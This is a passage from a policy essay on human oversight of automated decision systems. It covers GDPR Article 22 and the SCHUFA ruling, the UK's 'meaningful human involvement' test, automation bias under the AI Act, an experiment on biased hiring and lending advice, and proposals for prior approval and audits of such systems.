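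A tool that is right one time in 25 might still produce useful leads if detectives checked every one, but a chief who knows the error rate is responsible for making sure they do. The investigators seem to have been careless, but reprimanding one detective does not protect the next person the software picks out.

This can happen even in an office where, as noted earlier, caseworkers follow software because it protects them from blame. Ordinarily, a caseworker who accepted a wrong recommendation can say she followed the software. After a scandal, her managers can cite the rule that made her responsible for the decision, and no one has to examine the software to give either explanation.

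### What the law requires

#### Article 22 and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Article 22 also requires safeguards, which for decisions based on a contract or consent include at least the person's right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the result.

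An organisation could therefore hope to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the case was the Court's first chance to interpret the article. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

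On that view, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed to have decided nothing, and the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. SCHUFA would then need one of the exceptions, and would have to give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

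The judgment is based on the score's effect in practice, which is a better test than whether a person signed the decision. But it concerns a score that one company passes to another, and how it applies is less clear when the software and the employee belong to the same organisation. The test also doesn't measure over-reliance, because a bank that refuses everyone with a low score may be relying on it appropriately if the score is accurate and the bank has no better information. The new rights mostly help individuals challenge decisions about them. The Court also said that a national law authorising such scoring must require measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, which is closer to system review but falls short of an outside audit.

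#### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has since relaxed its version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

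An organisation owes people these safeguards only if its decisions are solely automated, so it has an incentive to describe its employees' involvement as meaningful. When it judges whether that involvement is meaningful, the Act requires it to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful through regulations approved by Parliament.

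In policing, a human reviewer can replace the safeguards altogether. If a force has a reason such as protecting an investigation, it need not tell a person about an automated decision or let her contest it, provided that someone promptly reconsiders the decision in a meaningful way. The reviewer then has to spot any mistake without hearing from the person most likely to know about it. The rules for the intelligence services are looser still. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody ever does.

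Between March and May, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), which enforces data protection law in Britain, consulted on draft guidance on the new rules. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Many employers appear to fall short. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the regulator contacted more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment software without effective human oversight. So small a group may not be typical, but these employers knew the regulator was asking and may have described their oversight favourably.

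#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or reduce risks, including risks to people's fundamental rights. As Barot explains, the overseer must be able to detect errors, depart from the output and stop the system. Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. The Act also requires vendors to test and document their systems, whereas many of the policies in Green's survey depend on oversight alone. None of these duties apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work together.

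*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act is difficult to enforce here because proving that an overseer was biased requires some idea of the right decision, and people may disagree about what is fair. Suppose a vendor designs a hiring program to select equal shares of men and women, but the recruiter thinks fairness means choosing whoever has the best test result. It is unclear whether she has to apply the vendor's idea of fairness or her own, so if she accepts the program's list, a court will struggle to say whether she over-relied on it. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias.

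### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They first had 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained programs to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" programs used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" programs also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

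Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair program's advice and a third saw the generic program's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the program clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They followed the fair and generic programs equally often. Yet the advice changed the overall pattern of their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair program showed no preference between men and women, and those with the generic program discriminated against women. The fair program did not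 remove the bias over nationality.

A system can pass on its bias even if its advice rarely changes people's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruiters see 100 pairs, each with one man and one woman, and would choose the woman in 52 of them. A program recommends the man every time and changes their minds in only five pairs. They now choose the woman in 47 pairs, so their slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men. Their override rate is 47%, which looks like vigorous oversight if nobody counts how many men and women they selected.

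This also explains why the Commission's accounts of the experiment seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because overseers could ignore the AI's advice and still perpetuate discrimination.

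Gaudeul and colleagues also found that people's own preferences for men or women, Germans or Italians, affected their choices about equally in all three groups. The programs therefore added a bias without making people's existing prejudices stronger. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

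Participants had only a few euros at stake, and most would have earned more by following either program every time. Those given the generic program therefore had a financial reason to discriminate, as some employers and lenders do. The experiment is a fair test of how professionals use advice while pursuing their employer's goals, but a weaker test of how an overseer would act if their only job were to look for discrimination.

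Barot describes a 2019 laboratory study by Green and a colleague in which people used a risk score to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They did worse than the score alone, could not judge how accurate either they or the algorithm were, and were biased against some kinds of defendant, which added to the algorithm's own bias. Neither experiment gave overseers a tally of results for each group, which they would need to notice a pattern. An agency that produced such a tally would already have begun to review the system.

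### How the two problems feed each other

Resistance to review and over-reliance could reinforce each other. An organisation might cite human oversight as a reason not to examine its system, and without an examination, nobody would measure whether staff rely on it too much. Staff who trust the output might dismiss complaints about it, and the shortage of successful complaints would make an examination seem unnecessary. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

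Organisations do cite human oversight in their defence. The Houston school district told a court that a hearing officer could consider other evidence, and when SCHUFA declined to explain a score, it said that its customers made the decisions. New York's hiring law exempts employers that give enough weight to a recruiter's judgement. The idea that this leads to fewer reviews is an inference, because nobody seems to have compared how often organisations review systems with and without a human in the loop. Some organisations praise the human safeguard and also examine the system, as DWP did with its advances model. Allegheny County said that its screeners' discretion prevented most harm, but it still disclosed the fault that let researchers study the screeners' decisions.

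The second step is nearly true by definition, because measuring over-reliance means checking many decisions against the right answers, which is a system review. But an organisation can review its software without learning about over-reliance, as with the New York audits.

The claim that trust leads staff to dismiss complaints has the weakest support. Experiments show that people sometimes follow a computer against evidence in front of them, and a complaint is a kind of evidence. But none of the experiments described so far tested how staff respond to complaints. The Post Office rejected subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon for years while insisting that the software was reliable. Some employees probably believed it, but the organisation also had money and the convictions of subpostmasters to protect, so it is unclear how much trust contributed. Staff may also reject a complaint because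 they have no power to change the result, as in Australia's aged care assessments.

If the last two steps occur, they can hide a large problem. In the earlier example, caseworkers at the imagined agency confirmed errors in 8,000 flagged claims, but 2,000 of those claims were correct. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 claimants complain, and staff who trust the score reject 180 of the complaints and uphold 20. The manager sees 20 mistakes in 8,000 decisions, or 0.25%, when the true rate is 25%.

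The agency could discover this without waiting for claimants to complain. If someone who cannot see the scores rechecks 200 of the 8,000 decisions, chosen at random, she should find about 50 mistakes. Allowing for chance, her estimate of the error rate would usually fall between 19% and 31%. This check would break the loop wherever it began, and it costs far less than rechecking every decision. But the manager has to be willing to order it, and all the reasons for resisting review apply to this check too.

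### What a human in the loop is still good for

People do catch errors, which is the obvious objection to Green. Allegheny's screeners noticed many scores that were too low, in a study that Green himself mentions as an exception. A hospital can reasonably expect a doctor to catch some of its software's mistakes, but somebody still has to measure how many she misses.

A person may also deserve a hearing even if the hearing does not make the decision more accurate. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to reducing bias. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain her circumstances to an official who can understand them, and to know who is responsible for the decision. Green cites research in which people felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them. He accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where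 a decision raises ethical questions or depends on context.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but a hearing loses most of its value if the official cannot change the result. An assessor who listens sympathetically but must apply the algorithm's funding level can offer little more than courtesy. An agency could also provide hearings without keeping an official in the loop. Software could make routine decisions, and anyone who objected could get a full hearing, though this would help only people who know they can object and are able to do so. A right to be heard is also compatible with system review. A claimant's hearing would be fairer if the official knew from a review that the software often misread cash wages.

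### Would prior approval work better?

Green would keep people involved in decisions but make the institution, rather than the operator, the main safeguard. He proposes doing this in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm.

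A well-tested algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needed a lot of discretion and the algorithm was poor, people would decide alone. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would test this in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring the system after introducing it.

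In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. For local governments, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them.

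The main advantage of this plan is its timing, because an agency has less to fear from a bad result before launch. The plan also makes the people who chose the system answer for it.

Full public review would take a lot of work, though. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that the layers of procedure American agencies already follow each made some decisions easier to review, but together make government slow and hard to understand. Changing one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Many of even those 445 systems would change before a full public review of them was finished.

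Delay can also harm the people the review is meant to protect. If the imagined agency checked 20,000 randomly chosen claims while it waited for approval, it would find about 2,000 errors, whereas the 20,000 claims its software flags contain 6,000. Each year of waiting could therefore leave 4,000 more errors uncorrected, including underpayments to claimants. But the review might find that the software flags too many older people, and spare thousands of them an unnecessary check. Whether the review is worth the delay depends on how serious the defects it finds are, which nobody knows beforehand.

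Green's plan also requires more evidence for algorithms than for the people they would assist. Kentucky's judges were inconsistent, and in some ways unfair, when they used their own discretion. If a council rejects a mediocre algorithm, the decisions may go back to people who make worse ones. Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its work in other ways, but the agency may not do so. A fairer test would be to compare the proposed arrangement with the current one and publish the error rates of both.

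Public approval is a limited safeguard, because voters may approve a harsh fraud detector that will never be used on them. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check, but it ended the project because of the trial's poor results, not their opposition.

Caputo would put more weight on such tests and less on procedure before each decision. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, evaluations and versions. They would need a new process only when changing the system amounted to changing the rules it applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. One audit could then support thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. This too is only a proposal. It would give agencies a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, and would work much better if somebody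 else chose the auditor, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.
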